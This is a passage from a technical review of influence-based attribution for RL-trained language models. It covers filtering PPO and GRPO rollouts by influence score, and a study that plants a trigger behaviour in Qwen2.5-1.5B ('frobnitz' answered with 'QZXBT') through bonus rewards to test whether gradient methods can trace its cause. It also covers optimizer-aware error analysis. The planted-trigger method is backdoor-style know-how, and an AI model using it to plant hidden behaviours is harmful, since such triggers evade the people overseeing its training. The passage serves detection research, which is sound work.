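| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the optimization effect helped, but including the sampling effect made almost no difference. Even the best correlations were only about 0.2. Two rounds give a rare behaviour little time to reinforce itself, so this is not strong evidence that the sampling effect is small over hundreds of rounds. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the size of the sampling effect, but they assume that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, and they say the effect could dominate in other settings.

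### Filtering rollouts by influence

Leaving out a rollout with a negative score should improve training. Hu and colleagues tested this by dropping low-scoring records before each PPO update. Their reward target uses the same records as the training, so at the start of a round a record's score is essentially its inner product with the average update. The filter removes records whose gradients oppose that average. In a simple grid game, many of these records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, which explains why removing them helps. When they trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to write less toxic text, the filter removed about half of the data and cut total training time by roughly three quarters.

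Liu and colleagues filter samples over windows of up to five rounds. They train normally, score all the samples, drop the worst ones and train again from the start of the window. On six simulated tasks, this method needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary PPO. On a similar toxicity task with GPT-Neo, it was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as filtering one round at a time.

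*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning. Its target is the log-probability of worked solutions that people prefer. A rollout's score is then essentially AK, so it is negative if the update would reward a response that conflicts with these solutions or penalise one that resembles them. NTHR addresses the second case. Shu, Zhang and Hullman's method drops every rollout with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

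The experiments covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths, physics and everyday reasoning. The method was significantly better than the baselines in 36 of 45 settings. For LLaMA-3-8B on grade-school maths, the share of correct responses rose from 55.7% with PPO to 68.3% with the method. The share of problems with at least one correct response in eight rose less, from 87.6% to 90.4%. Dropping half of the rollouts at random worked less well, so the choice of rollouts matters. But the filter also uses the worked solutions at every step, which ordinary PPO does not. Training PPO with a small added supervised loss on the same solutions would show how much of the gain comes from this extra information.

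Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning, such as wrong intermediate steps or missing calculations, in rollouts with correct answers. These flaws were more common among the rollouts that the filter dropped. The reward alone could not have separated these rollouts because it depended only on the outcome.

These filters work, but they mostly need to predict the next few updates. Finding the cause of a behaviour that a model learned hundreds of steps ago is harder.

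### A planted behaviour

Testing attribution on such a behaviour requires knowing its real cause. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association in a 200-step supervised warm-up on ten examples, then went through 1,000 GRPO steps. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus reward if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus, about 9% of the total. The study includes BehaviorTrace, a set of open tools for running such tests.

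Nautiyal repeated the training with three random seeds. On 20 test prompts with "frobnitz", the final models produced "QZXBT" 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

An earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training, included a causal check. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change it. This is good evidence that the bonus strengthened the behaviour, although with 20 prompts, a 15-point drop is only three answers. On the first seed, the rate was still about 65% without the boosted rollouts, presumably because of the warm-up.

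Each attribution method then ranked all the rollouts. The table gives the share of boosted rollouts at the top of the ranking, counting as many places as there were boosted rollouts:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behaviour (GAS) | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
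| Expected by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The methods found steps on which the model was learning something, but they did not identify the rollouts that taught it the behaviour. Ranking by gradient size (third row) uses no information about the behaviour, yet it reached 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance level, so a high score does not show that a method traced the behaviour. The bonus created reward differences within groups that would otherwise have contributed no gradient, so the steps with boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients. These rankings also used one gradient per step, shared by all its rollouts, so they could not separate rollouts within a step. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was close to chance.

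Nautiyal therefore also computed gradients for individual rollouts. The training logs did not contain the original text, so the test used new rollouts from a checkpoint at step 100, and measured how often a rollout with "QZXBT" ranked above one without it in the same group. By then, 82% to 93% of rollouts contained the word, and one without it was unusual for the model. As a result, a rollout's average token log-probability, or fluency, predicted the presence of the word at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for fluency, the results were as follows, with 0.5 expected by chance:

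| Seed | Cosine with the behaviour | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The results on the second seed suggest that the gradient's direction identifies the behaviour and its size does not, while those on the first seed suggest the opposite. Even using a new set of rollouts from the same checkpoint changed the results. On seed 1, the cosine's result fell from 0.624 to 0.526.

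In Nautiyal's experiments, one result held on all three seeds. The gradient of the trigger word alone was more similar to a target taken from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses (cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295) than to one taken from the word placed artificially at the start of a reply (−0.027, 0.002 and −0.111). Both targets involve the same word, so the difference must come from the context. The signal probably disappears at the level of whole rollouts because one word contributes little to the gradient of a long response.

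The experiment covers only one small model, one algorithm and one planted word, and the supervised warm-up had already taught the model the association. A text search for that word would also find the responsible rollouts more easily than any gradient method. Attribution would be most useful for behaviours with no such marker, like flattery, but it is unclear whether the token-level result extends to them.

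### Where the errors come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measures the errors in supervised training, where there is no sampling effect. The researchers removed an example from a single step, repeated the rest of the training and compared the change in loss with the estimates. Their baseline already includes the optimization effect but assumes plain gradient steps, while their new method follows Adam's running averages. The table gives rank correlations with the measured changes for models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam:

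| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the optimizer roughly doubled most of the correlations. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, which gets worse with a higher learning rate and with more training after the step being traced. Rounding errors and other hardware effects mattered much less. In small image classifiers, the corrected ranking was almost perfect for examples used shortly before the end of training.

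These results suggest that attribution should work best for recent updates. Nautiyal used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the higher learning rate used for Llama, and looked for causes at least 800 steps before the end of training. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but long-range attribution would be difficult in a run like Nautiyal's even without the sampling effect.

### Checking an attribution

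Ranking by gradient size is the check that takes the least compute, since it requires no target and no additional gradients. A method that does no better than this ranking has not been shown to detect the behaviour. It also helps to work out the best score any method could achieve. With one gradient per step, even a perfect ranking of steps would have found only 55% to 58% of Nautiyal's boosted rollouts.

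When most of the model's responses already show the behaviour, fluency needs a separate control. One can correct for the average log-probability, as Nautiyal did, or compare only pairs of rollouts with similar averages. The second option needs more data, and only one of the three seeds had at least 100 such pairs.

The target should come from responses that show the behaviour. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, offers a way to build a target for behaviours that are easier to recognise than to define. The user generates several rollouts, a language model rates how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and the gradient of a GRPO loss with these ratings as rewards becomes the target. As in a GRPO update, anything the rollouts share equally cancels out. Researchers have used this method to look for the training data behind emergent misalignment. The target can still reflect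 fluency if the rollouts that show the behaviour are also more fluent.

Attribution results also need several training runs and several sets of rollouts from each model. A confidence interval from a single set of rollouts does not include the variation between training runs or between sets of rollouts, and in Nautiyal's experiment each was large enough to reverse the conclusion.

The most direct test is to retrain without the rollouts that the method ranked highest. This test includes the sampling effect only if the model generates new rollouts after the removal instead of training on the recorded ones. For comparison, Nautiyal removed other rollouts at random, but many of these may have come from groups with equal rewards, which produce no gradient. A stricter test would remove low-ranked rollouts with gradients as large as those of the highest-ranked ones.
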